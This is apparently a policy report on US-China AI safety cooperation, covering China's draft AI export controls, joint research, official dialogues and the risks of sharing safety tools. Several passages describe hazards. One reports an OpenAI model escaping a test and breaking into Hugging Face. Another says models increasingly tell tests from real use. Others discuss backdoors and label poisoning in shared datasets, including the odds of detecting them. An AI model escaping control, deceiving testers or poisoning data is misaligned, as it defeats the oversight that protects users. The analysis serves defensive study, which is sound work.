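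On 16 October 2026, the commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry proposed in Announcement No. 48 to add 40 technologies to the catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. Fourteen would be prohibited and 26 restricted.

The draft would prohibit exports of large models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service. China's Data Security Law uses this term for data that bears on national security, the main arteries of the economy and other vital public interests. The draft would also prohibit exports of certain high-performance agents built for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. For other large models, Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which goes through the annex item by item, gives three thresholds. A model's technology becomes restricted if the model meets any one of them:

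- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The compute threshold is the same number as in the rescinded American rule. A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. If a model used all of its 2 trillion parameters for every token, it would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 8 trillion tokens. But most very large models now use only a small part of their parameters at a time. If the same model used 50 billion per token, it would need

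10²⁶ / (6 × 5 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁴

tokens, or about 330 trillion. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion. For models of this type, the parameter threshold would therefore usually apply long before the compute threshold.

Because the threshold is based on ranking, an unchanged model could be restricted in March and unrestricted in June if other companies' models had overtaken it.

荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, names models that the draft rules might cover. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. 荣 expects the rules to have little effect on the models that are already open and more on the closed ERNIE 5.0. This is a journalist's interpretation, as the ministry names no models.

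### "Already" public

The announcement excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar means. The proposed controls therefore don't cover a dataset that has been on Hugging Face since 2023, whatever it contains.

For new releases, 商务部 (2026) says in questions and answers issued the same day that open-sourcing AI technology will qualify for "automatic licensing and other facilitation", so exporters can go ahead more or less as soon as they report the export. The same treatment would apply to joint research that uses foreign resources and to work on international standards. Exporters would still need a licence, because the Chinese draft treats publishing a listed technology as an export that needs prior approval, whereas under American law publication removes a technology from control.

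One part of the announcement is already in force. Since 16 October, anyone exporting a technology in the draft catalogue has had to register with the ministry first. This requirement lasts until the final catalogue takes effect. It applies when a Chinese owner sells the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and in any other case the ministry specifies. It also covers exports already under way on that date.

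MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered several recent and forthcoming models with China's Ministry of Commerce, both for open-source release and for licensing abroad (第一财经, *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续*, 2026). DeepSeek had registered too, according to an account linked to the state broadcaster (cited in 财联社, *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心*, 2026). The same account said that companies can carry on commercialising "as usual" (quoted in Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026).

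These registrations took at most a week, which suggests that the process is quick for large companies. They also suggest that companies think they should register open-source releases. It is less clear how a university would register one, because the ministry asks for the recipient, country and expected value of the export, and a laboratory that posts code on GitHub knows none of these.

The public had until 15 November to comment. On 28 October, Token Runner found no final catalogue on the ministry's pages, and on 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed. No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

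### Four cases

Neither government has ruled on safety tools as such, so the answers in this table are readings of the two sets of rules:

| What someone shares | US rules | Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|
| A new public version of an editing library | Outside the rules once it is public | Probably not listed |
| A small guard model's weights, made public | Outside the rules once they are public | Probably below the thresholds |
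| An unpublished test set, sent privately | Depends on the contents, the recipient and any plan to publish | Probably not listed, but the public-domain exemption can't help |
| An AI tool that finds software vulnerabilities | Outside the rules once it is public, while some private transfers need a licence | Restricted, and prohibited if it generates malicious code |

If Zhejiang University posts a new version of EasyEdit, its library for editing models, the American rules don't stop anyone in the United States from downloading it. An American who contributes code in public is publishing that code. The AI part of the Chinese draft concerns large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, and nothing in the published descriptions of the draft seems to cover an editing library.

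If the final catalogue covered editing methods, the exemption would protect the versions already on GitHub but not later ones. The team might have to report each release that added a new method. With automatic licensing, this would be more a nuisance than an obstacle, though a small university team has less time for paperwork than DeepSeek.

**A guard model.** The largest Qwen3Guard has 8 billion parameters, a 250th of the Chinese threshold. Using Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens, its compute comes to about

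6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is less than 2% of the limit. Fine-tuning it into a guard added little to that.

The ranking test is harder to apply. Qwen3Guard had the best average scores in Alibaba's own comparison of guard models, and "mainstream public evaluations" might conceivably include a leaderboard for guards. It seems more likely that the ministries mean evaluations of general capability, since they want to control the most powerful models, but the published descriptions are unclear on this point.

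The rule on data also applies to models of any size. According to 荣, the draft restricts models trained on China's "important data", a category below core data, and then offered as a service. A small guard trained on confidential police records of fraud, for example, might fall under this rule. A guard fine-tuned from a restricted model might too, because it would keep the large model's parameters. Foreign customers could still use either through an online service run from China, since 商务部 excludes access through apps, websites and programming interfaces from the controls. It also excludes lightweight versions that run on a user's own device, which is how many people would use the smallest guards.

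Suppose an American university sends a Chinese laboratory 500 unpublished test questions. If both intend to publish the questions with their results, Sections 734.7 and 734.8 probably exclude them from the regulations, even before publication. If they plan to keep the questions secret, which is the best way to prevent developers from training on them, neither exclusion applies and the test set falls under export law.

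That doesn't necessarily mean a licence. Ordinary questions about fraud or self-harm would most likely be EAR99, and the university could send them freely to Tsinghua but not to Z.ai. Detailed technical questions about producing dangerous pathogens or chemical weapons could fall under specific controls, whoever received them. WMDP, a test of weapons-related knowledge, was filtered to remove sensitive information before it was published.

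In the other direction, the Chinese draft doesn't seem to list test sets. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions "AI information processing technologies" among the restricted items. A cautious university might ask the ministry whether that includes datasets. If it did, the public-domain exemption wouldn't apply, because the test set wouldn't be public, but automatic licensing for joint research might. China's data laws could add conditions if the questions contained personal records or important data.

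This case matters most for mutual recognition of evaluations, since testers would need to exchange sensitive tests in confidence. Both governments could ease such exchanges without changing their other rules, for example by issuing a general licence for named testing institutes. American law already has an exception for sharing some low-level technology, even with organisations on the Entity List, to develop standards that will be published. That exception might cover a shared method for scoring answers, but probably not a secret test set.

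The Chinese draft applies directly to **vulnerability finders**. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) lists AI-assisted vulnerability discovery among the restricted technologies and AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code among the prohibited ones. Many security tools do some of both. A program that finds a flaw often writes a short attack to prove the flaw is real, and that attack may look much like malicious code.

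If the tool only finds flaws, its developers could probably publish a new version under an automatic licence. If the ministry decided that the tool generates malicious code, the developers couldn't export it at all, and publishing it worldwide would presumably count as export. A tool that was public before the rules took effect would be exempt, even if a new one with the same abilities would be banned.

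A separate Chinese rule covers the tool's findings. Since September 2021, China has forbidden people to give details of an undisclosed vulnerability to any foreign organisation or individual except the maker of the affected product. A Chinese laboratory could therefore share its tool with a British partner under licence but be unable to share the new flaws the tool found.

The American regulations also control software specially designed to create, deliver or command "intrusion software", which breaks into a device and evades its defences. This control may cover an exploit generator but usually not an ordinary bug finder. An exception allows many private transfers, but its terms are stricter for China. Published code of either kind is outside the regulations.

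This matters for safety research because some safety tests measure hacking ability. CyBench and Shanghai AI Laboratory's PACEbench are sets of targets to attack, not tools for finding vulnerabilities. But a group that tests hacking agents usually builds an agent to run the tests, and a capable one could fit the description of a restricted tool.

The draft also sets numerical thresholds for general agents. According to 荣, these include splitting a task into at least 20 steps, coordinating at least 60 agents and using at least 200 outside tools, with minimum success rates for each. An automated system that sends dozens of agents to look for weaknesses in a chatbot might qualify, although most academic test code is far simpler.

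### Limits companies set themselves

A company can hold a model back without a government order. In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step, for example by starting with a few testers or an online service and publishing the weights later if nothing goes badly wrong. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four versions from smallest to largest over nine months. Z.ai has used a staged release for GLM-5.3.

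Releasing a model in stages changes how the export rules apply. The proposed controls don't cover a Chinese company while it offers a model only as an online service, even if the model is above the thresholds. When the company publishes that model's weights, it is exporting restricted technology and needs the automatic licence. Under American law, weights that a developer has shared only with chosen testers don't count as published, so sending them to some recipients may still require a licence.

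Some Chinese AI companies have signed voluntary safety commitments, written in general terms. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories promise to set thresholds for severe risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below those thresholds. In December 2024, DeepSeek was among 17 companies that signed a set of Chinese safety commitments, which include testing models and being more open about them. SemiAnalysis found that leading Chinese companies publish safety results for very few of their models, which suggests that the promise of openness has had little effect so far.

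All of these commitments apply to models, and none requires Peking University to withhold a dataset or Alibaba to release a guard model in stages. Tool makers sometimes limit access for their own reasons. The ChiSafe-PAS team, for example, shares its prompts only on request. If the team also forbids recipients to pass the prompts on, the prompts may no longer count as published under US export rules.

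### Signals of tiered rules for open weights

The October draft could have been much stricter. In July 2026, Chinese officials discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). RANE adds that the limits might have covered both open-weight and closed models, and that officials considered making the theft or leaking of proprietary AI technology a national security offence. It also notes that GLM-5.2 was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities, which gave Beijing an example of a Chinese model posing the same danger.

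The export rules so far divide models into tiers. Most models can still be exported without a licence. The largest and best need one, which is granted automatically if the company releases them openly. Models trained on core data can't be exported. An official Chinese governance framework from September 2025 had already proposed grading AI risks by a system's level of intelligence, where people use it and how widely. It also warned that a flaw in an open model can spread to everything built on it.

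The largest and best models require a licence, but for now a company that releases one openly would get the licence almost automatically. The ministry could make the licence harder to get without changing the thresholds, for example after a serious cyberattack that used a Chinese model. The US order of June 2026 shows how quickly a government can act when it is worried about hacking.

Tighter rules on models would also affect some safety tools, even if the tools stayed freely available. EasyEdit changes a model's weights, and EasyEdit2 and Llama Scope need access to its internal activations. None of them works on a model that researchers can reach only through an online service. If the best Chinese models became available abroad only through such services, foreign researchers could still run SafetyBench or SALAD-Bench on them, but they would have to do editing, steering and interpretability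 work on older or weaker models.

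## What scientific exchange takes place

Researchers in China and the United States can legally publish together and use each other's public code, and many do. Scientists from both countries also meet to agree on research priorities, and in September 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue on AI. So far, usable safety tools have come from ordinary joint research, while the meetings and official talks have produced statements and plans.

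### Co-authored papers

China became the main source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers in 2017, when it overtook Britain, according to Bucknall and colleagues. They left out incomplete data for 2023 and 2024, so their figures cover almost nothing written since ChatGPT appeared. They also count a paper with American, Chinese and British authors once for China and once for Britain. Most American safety research has no foreign author, so China's ranking applies to only a minority of papers.

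American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, partly because both countries publish so much. In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) corrected for this using nearly two million AI papers published from 1990 to 2021 and listed in OpenAlex, an open research database. For each year, they built random networks in which every country kept, on average, its total number of collaborations and its number of partner countries. They then compared the real number of joint papers for each pair of countries with the number in the random networks.

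A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the comparison works. Suppose there are 1,000 collaborations between pairs of countries, of which 600 involve the United States and 500 involve China. Each collaboration has two partners, so there are 2,000 places to fill, and random pairing would produce about

600 × 500 / 2,000 = 150

collaborations between the two. If the real number is 120, they work together 80% as often as expected. Now suppose that all the totals double, so that the expected number is 300, and the real number rises to 220. American and Chinese researchers now write far more papers together than before, but only 73% as many as expected.

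The number of joint American and Chinese papers grew after 2000, but it fell further and further behind what the model predicted, as did the number of times the two countries cited each other. From 2017 to 2021, the United States and China did not have an unusually strong tie with each other, though the United States had such ties with 46 countries and China with 17, including Pakistan and Vietnam.

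Britain and Germany grew closer to the United States and further from China, while France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel grew closer to both. Singapore moved towards China and away from the United States. A Chinese university and one in Singapore jointly developed the editing method AlphaEdit.

Gallo and colleagues studied AI research as a whole, and safety researchers may behave differently. Their data also ends before the boom in language models. Their findings still suggest that the large number of joint papers is a poor sign of closeness between the two countries.

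### What security rules changed

Since about 2018, the United States and other governments have tightened their rules on research with China, for example by requiring scientists to disclose foreign ties. Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, a draft conference paper, looked for the effect in China's publication record. China published about 604,000 papers in 2018 and 1.31 million in 2025. Papers with only Chinese authors rose from roughly 464,000 to 1.08 million, so papers with a foreign co-author rose from about 140,000 to 230,000. But the share of papers with a foreign co-author fell from 23% to 18%, because purely Chinese research grew faster.

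Between 2018 and 2022, the share fell in all 20 fields that Wagner could analyse. Psychology lost 17 percentage points, while computer science, engineering and similar fields lost only about three to six. This suggests that the new rules did not drive the decline, since they would be expected to affect fields with military uses most. Wagner argues that researchers at the front of a fast-moving field value their partners enough to put up with more paperwork and suspicion.

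That explanation is plausible, but the data can't establish it, and Wagner doesn't claim to measure the effect of any policy. The figures combine partners from all countries, so Chinese computer scientists could have replaced many American co-authors with British or Singaporean ones without changing the share of international papers. That share also had more room to fall in fields where it began higher.

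Wagner also compared the wording of computer science papers from before and after 2018 in a preliminary sample. Security-related words became less common in the titles and abstracts of papers from China, although they became more common worldwide. Some authors may have chosen safer words for the same work, or Chinese researchers may have moved to other subjects. If authors did change their wording, a keyword search for joint work on AI security would miss some of it.

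Companies have also carried ideas between the countries. Bucknall and colleagues cite Microsoft Research Asia, which opened in 1998. In 2015 a team there led by Kaiming He introduced residual networks, in which a layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing the input. Nearly all large language models now use this design, including the ones researchers edit with EasyEdit.

### Meetings that produced shared texts

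The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and the West, who sign short joint statements. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, or deceiving its developers. In Venice that September, they called for international funds for independent research on safety and on ways to verify that developers keep their commitments.

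A red line needs a test that shows when a model has crossed it, and the statements didn't include one. Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested models for self-replication and deception, two of the dangers on the Beijing list. The dialogues may have encouraged this work, but British testers were also measuring self-replication, so the overlap between the list and the laboratory's tests is weak evidence of the dialogues' influence.

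The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the research on what advanced AI can do and how to manage its risks. The 2026 edition warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes safety test results harder to trust. The report gives governments a common account of the evidence but doesn't develop tools.

In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) turn that evidence into a research agenda. They say that 29 national governments back Bengio's report. The agenda came out of a meeting in Singapore on 18 and 19 May 2026, with more than 100 participants from 13 countries. Five of the 14 steering committee members work at Chinese organisations: Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory, Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of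 Tsinghua University, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. Oskar Galeev, also of Concordia AI, was a lead writer alongside Casper and Mindermann.

Several of the agenda's priorities are tools that developers in different countries could share or build together:

- filters that remove weapons-related material and images of child sexual abuse from training data
- methods for removing dangerous knowledge from an open-weight model so that later fine-tuning can't easily restore it
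- harder tests of hacking ability, and studies of how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon
- safety benchmarks that work in many languages
- secure systems that let outside testers examine a company's models

Training-data filters are especially relevant to China, whose companies publish the weights of many of their models. Casper and Mindermann call careful filtering the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. Teaching a model something it never learned takes more work than fine-tuning away its refusals.

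The agenda calls for testers to document how they set up a model when they evaluate it. Mutual recognition of test results would also require this documentation. The agenda also suggests that governments and companies may benefit from sharing carefully defined risk thresholds, even with competitors.

Casper and Mindermann compare such sharing to that between Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but exchange safety information. They say each side would lose little or no competitive advantage by agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what its researchers learn. They rely partly on Bucknall and colleagues for this claim, but at least five people, including Bengio and Mindermann, contributed to both texts, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than if separate groups had reached the same view.

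The contributors include staff from Huawei, Alibaba, ByteDance and CAICT, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes. No one from CAISI, the American government's testing centre, is listed.

The participants in the meeting made few binding commitments. They contributed as individuals and commented on drafts, and nobody had to promise money, staff or code. By Bucknall and colleagues' definitions, this is coordination, in which each side pursues a shared goal separately, rather than collaboration, in which they do the work together. The meeting seems to have produced no new tool so far, though it took place less than seven months ago. AlphaEdit, by contrast, is a jointly written paper with its code online.

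### Official talks

The American and Chinese governments have worked together on AI much less than scientists or companies have. They held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither the talks nor the agreement involved technical tools.

Talks resumed in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations. The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. China's commerce ministry later called this round the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The round was the first only under that mechanism, since the Geneva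 meeting had taken place more than two years earlier.

Five days after the New York talks, during Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and the Chinese government calls the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for informing each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report, quotes both announcements, which differ slightly on timing. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", and China expected it "in November".

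The American list of subjects included testing. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes a speech on 10 November in which Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". That could include comparing benchmarks or grading methods, but he didn't mention shared code, datasets or test questions. According to the same article, President Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

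Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said that American companies had to stay ahead because attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models.

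It is unclear whether the November session of the dialogue took place. Neither account of the presidents' meeting, which was a separate event, mentions a session. On 24 November, a photo caption in Gilad Abiri's Caixin essay *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month. By early December, neither government seems to have published an agenda or a result. Abiri suggests that the countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, where shared tests would be useful.

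EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. The two governments would also need to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report. Otherwise, one might not report an escaped AI agent or a large cyberattack that the other would have wanted to hear about at once.

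China's foreign ministry said in September that it was willing to continue its dialogue with the United States but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China also initiated the World AI Cooperation Organization. Gallo and colleagues describe its purpose as coordinating AI regulation between countries, which need not involve sharing safety tools.

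### Visas, partners and conferences

Many joint projects need people to travel, which has become harder. In May 2020, Trump signed a proclamation that barred Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States if they had ties to institutions supporting China's "military-civil fusion" strategy. The government published no list of these institutions, so applicants couldn't easily tell whether the rule covered them. Students who were kept out could still download datasets and post code on GitHub, but they couldn't train in an American laboratory.

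Between 2018 and 2022, Chinese scientists already in the United States risked investigation under the Justice Department's China Initiative, which pursued researchers suspected of hiding links with China or stealing technology. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. Cases like Chen's may have discouraged other researchers from working with colleagues in China even when the law allowed it.

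Universities also expect researchers to check their partners. Bucknall and colleagues report that, under national guidance, academics should typically consider political conditions in the partner's country, whether the partner has military links and whether others could misuse the results. Academics may also have to look up the partner on sanctions lists and the technology on export control lists. Bucknall and colleagues point out that these checks involve little scrutiny of the particular technology. A researcher may therefore learn that a Chinese laboratory is an acceptable partner without getting any advice on whether a joint test of weapons knowledge is wise.

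A university can restrict collaboration more than the law requires. Being on the US government's Entity List doesn't itself bar a company from joint research, but MIT ended a research partnership with the Chinese speech-recognition company iFlytek in February 2020, a few months after the company was listed.

Conferences and journals have had similar trouble interpreting the rules. In May 2019, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which publishes many computing journals, barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers after the US added the company to its Entity List. It lifted the ban within days, once the Commerce Department clarified the rules. Even a short ban can persuade Chinese researchers that they need their own journals and conferences.

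China's law requiring foreign nonprofits to work through a local partner or a registered office applies to meetings as well as grants. The organisers of the 2024 dialogue in Beijing worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the country's best-known AI laboratories. A year later, the US government put the academy on the Entity List. American scientists may still attend meetings it hosts, but their universities now have a reason to question the partnership.

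## Arguments for and against coordinating through shared tools

Advocates of technical cooperation think China and the United States can make AI safer by sharing tools, even while they compete over AI itself. Their argument rests on five claims:

- Some AI risks cross borders, so each country has reason to care how safe the other's systems are.
- Both countries need similar safety tools.
- Sharing these tools does more for safety than for a rival's power.
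- Users can check what they receive.
- Deliberate coordination achieves something that publishing the tools doesn't.

Someone could accept everything on this list except the last claim and conclude that researchers should simply go on publishing.

### Risks that cross borders

An AI accident or attack in one country can do damage in another. Casper and Mindermann are especially worried about open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. They estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. In the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du point to cyber incidents that could spread through third countries and shared software. The OpenAI model that escaped from a test in the summer of 2026 broke into Hugging Face, which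 distributes BeaverTails and many other Chinese tools.

Many harms from AI are deliberate, and a safety dataset can't stop a government from misusing its own model. *Red Lines*, a 2026 report by Daniel Remler for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, argues that the gravest risks from Chinese AI come from the Communist Party's own use of it for cyber operations, surveillance and influence campaigns.

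This objection narrows the claim but does not refute it, because both governments have reason to fear some of the dangers Remler describes. He also warns that poorly guarded Chinese models could help criminals, terrorists and other hostile states, and he accepts that some dangers, such as uncontrolled autonomous behaviour, may not be specific to Chinese systems.

### Whether both countries need the same tools

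*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a collection of public statements in which leaders in China and the United States worry about losing control of AI. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University lists the shared risks as AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control over agents. Most American lists would include the same three. According to Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September 2026, explicitly adds loss of control.

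Sceptics reply that Chinese officials mean something else by "safety". Charles Sun explains in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (2026) that companies are legally required to register a generative AI model before offering it to the Chinese public. The application must include the results of content-safety tests that cover 31 risks. Remler concludes that Chinese AI governance "is not about safety in the Western sense" but an instrument of political control.

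He is right about much of the regulation, but political control and safety can coexist. Thorbecke suggests that a party obsessed with control has little reason to let autonomous machines operate unchecked. Foreign users can also remove the political items from many of the tools. The two countries' needs therefore overlap on particular dangers, such as hacking, but not on everything that either calls safety. The registration rules give Chinese companies a stronger reason to pay for content tests than for tests of severe risks, so demand for severe-risk tests may be weaker than official statements suggest.

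### Whom sharing helps

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both sides wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early designs were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

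AI safety tools can be hard to separate from the technology they protect. Some safety work also improves a model's general abilities, a side effect called a capability externality. Bucknall and colleagues give RLHF as an example and cite Peking University's Safe RLHF paper, in which training made Alpaca more helpful as well as less harmful. A company could use the same code mainly to build a more useful chatbot. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, add that some safety measures may themselves require advanced capabilities. A government may therefore be unable to spread safety without also spreading capability.

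Benchmarks can hide the problem. *Safetywashing* (2024) warns that developers can raise some safety scores just by making a model more capable, without reducing the overall risk. Suppose a model answers every question with 70% confidence and gets 70% right. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, is

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

A more capable model that is 90% confident and 90% accurate scores

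0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09,

and lower is better. But the second model is no better than the first at knowing how reliable it is. Both match their confidence to their accuracy perfectly, so a measure of calibration alone gives each an error of zero. If two countries worked together to improve Brier scores, they might simply produce more capable models. *Safetywashing* therefore recommends measures that control for general ability, as calibration error does.

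### Four risks in four areas

Bucknall and colleagues identify four ways in which cooperating on safety research could backfire. It could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, advance a rival's capabilities in particular, expose sensitive information, or give a partner openings to do harm. They consider these risks in four areas of work:

- Verification means confirming a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it.
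- Protocols are written procedures, such as companies' safety frameworks and standards for reporting incidents.
- Infrastructure is whatever supports safety research from outside the model, from computing clusters to code packages.
- Evaluations measure what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

Their assessments, in brief, are:

| Area | Capabilities everywhere | A rival's capabilities | Sensitive information | Openings for harm |
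|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely to advance, unless checks uncover unknown properties of a model | Low risk if both sides check only claims they already know | Inspectors could learn about chips or data-centre security | A partner could hide a backdoor that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols | Unlikely to advance, because protocols mostly record existing knowledge | Minimal risk where knowledge is already shared | Partners can avoid sensitive topics | No direct access to AI systems, but states may bend standards to suit themselves |
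| Infrastructure | General research software could speed up other AI work, though perhaps only slightly | Some risk, but partners could more easily notice a rival's progress on a shared system | High for national computing systems, low for most testing platforms | Partners could misuse computing power or plant backdoors |
| Evaluations | Little direct effect, but a hard test can become a target | Methods that draw out a model's best performance also make it more useful | High for hacking or weapons, low for bias | Limited for jointly written benchmarks, higher for joint tests on private systems |

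Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be less challenging areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols need little access to anyone's technology. Verification can work like the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. These areas still carry risks, such as a possible backdoor in verification. Bucknall and colleagues don't advise against cooperating on infrastructure and evaluations. They assess the risks and leave the benefits to later work, and a riskier project could still be more worthwhile.

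Casper and Mindermann cite this framework when they name "certain" risk evaluations as an area of mutual interest. Their reading is more favourable than the overall verdict on evaluations, but compatible with it. Bucknall and colleagues see only a limited risk that a partner could do harm through a jointly written benchmark, and think cooperating on the software that runs evaluations would probably avoid several problems of cooperating on the tests themselves.

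Most Chinese safety tools belong to the two harder areas, infrastructure (such as EasyEdit and OpenCompass) and evaluations (such as SafetyBench and SALAD-Bench). Chinese developers already publish these tools and foreigners already download some of them, which shows that some work in the harder areas can go ahead without an agreement between governments. It also shows that the categories are broad. A shared supercomputer and a free code library are both infrastructure, but only the supercomputer gives a partner expensive equipment to misuse.

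It doesn't show that everything in those areas is safe to share. Developers choose what to publish, and testers such as CAISI keep some of their benchmarks private. Downloading a file also doesn't give anyone access to another laboratory's servers or unreleased models, as a joint project might. If a rival did gain from a published tool, outsiders would have trouble detecting it, because a chatbot could improve slightly for many reasons.

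### An editing library, a dataset and a biology test

Applying the four risks to particular tools gives a clearer answer than applying them to whole areas.

An editing library such as EasyEdit probably adds little to AI capabilities in any country. It gives a rival no special advantage, because anyone can download the code and it contains no state secrets. The main concern is that attackers could use the library to plant false facts in models, though withholding it would do little to stop them, because the research papers explain how the methods work. Someone could also tamper with the library itself so that it makes extra changes to the models people edit.

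A safety dataset such as BeaverTails poses a somewhat greater capability risk. Its judgements of helpfulness can make a chatbot more useful, and its harmful answers can train a model to misbehave. But those answers probably teach a criminal little, because Alpaca-7B, which wrote them, is weak by current standards. A new dataset with detailed answers from a leading model would be much more dangerous, even if it covered the same harm categories. Sensitive information is a minor concern if the developers have removed personal data. Someone could also corrupt the labels, which would make models trained on them less safe.

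A test of dangerous biological knowledge raises all four concerns. Remler reports that DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with a human average of 22.6%. He concludes that the model can troubleshoot laboratory work better than trained virologists. A written test can't establish that, but a result like this can help a government decide which models to study more closely. It can also help someone who wants to make a weapon choose which model to try. A developer with bad intentions could use the test to measure progress, and the questions might show which steps experts find hardest.

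The two countries could share the scoring method and some results without exchanging the test questions. Bucknall and colleagues mention early demonstrations of secure environments that keep test data private. In principle, one side could supply a model and the other the questions, and each would see only the score. Both would have to trust the software that ran the test.

### What inspection can detect

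A backdoor is a hidden feature that changes how a program or model behaves when a particular trigger appears. Public inspection gives some protection, but how much depends on what people inspect.

Code is the easiest to check, because a programmer can read what it does. A digital fingerprint can then confirm that a user has the same file that a reviewer approved, but not that the file is harmless. Every new version needs another review, and so do the outside libraries that most tools load. Public code can also contain honest mistakes, like the bugs in EasyEdit. A saboteur would try to make a flaw hard to notice or disguise it as an honest mistake.

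Large datasets are harder to inspect. Suppose someone alters 100 of the roughly 100,000 question-and-answer pairs in BeaverTails. A reviewer who reads 500 pairs chosen at random has a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

of seeing at least one of the altered pairs. Reading 3,000 raises this to about 95%, but the reviewer would still have to recognise the change as deliberate. A computer can check every pair, as Kumar and colleagues did with their PKU-SafeRLHF sample. Such checks are good at finding common faults. A few well-disguised ones could easily look like ordinary disagreement between annotators.

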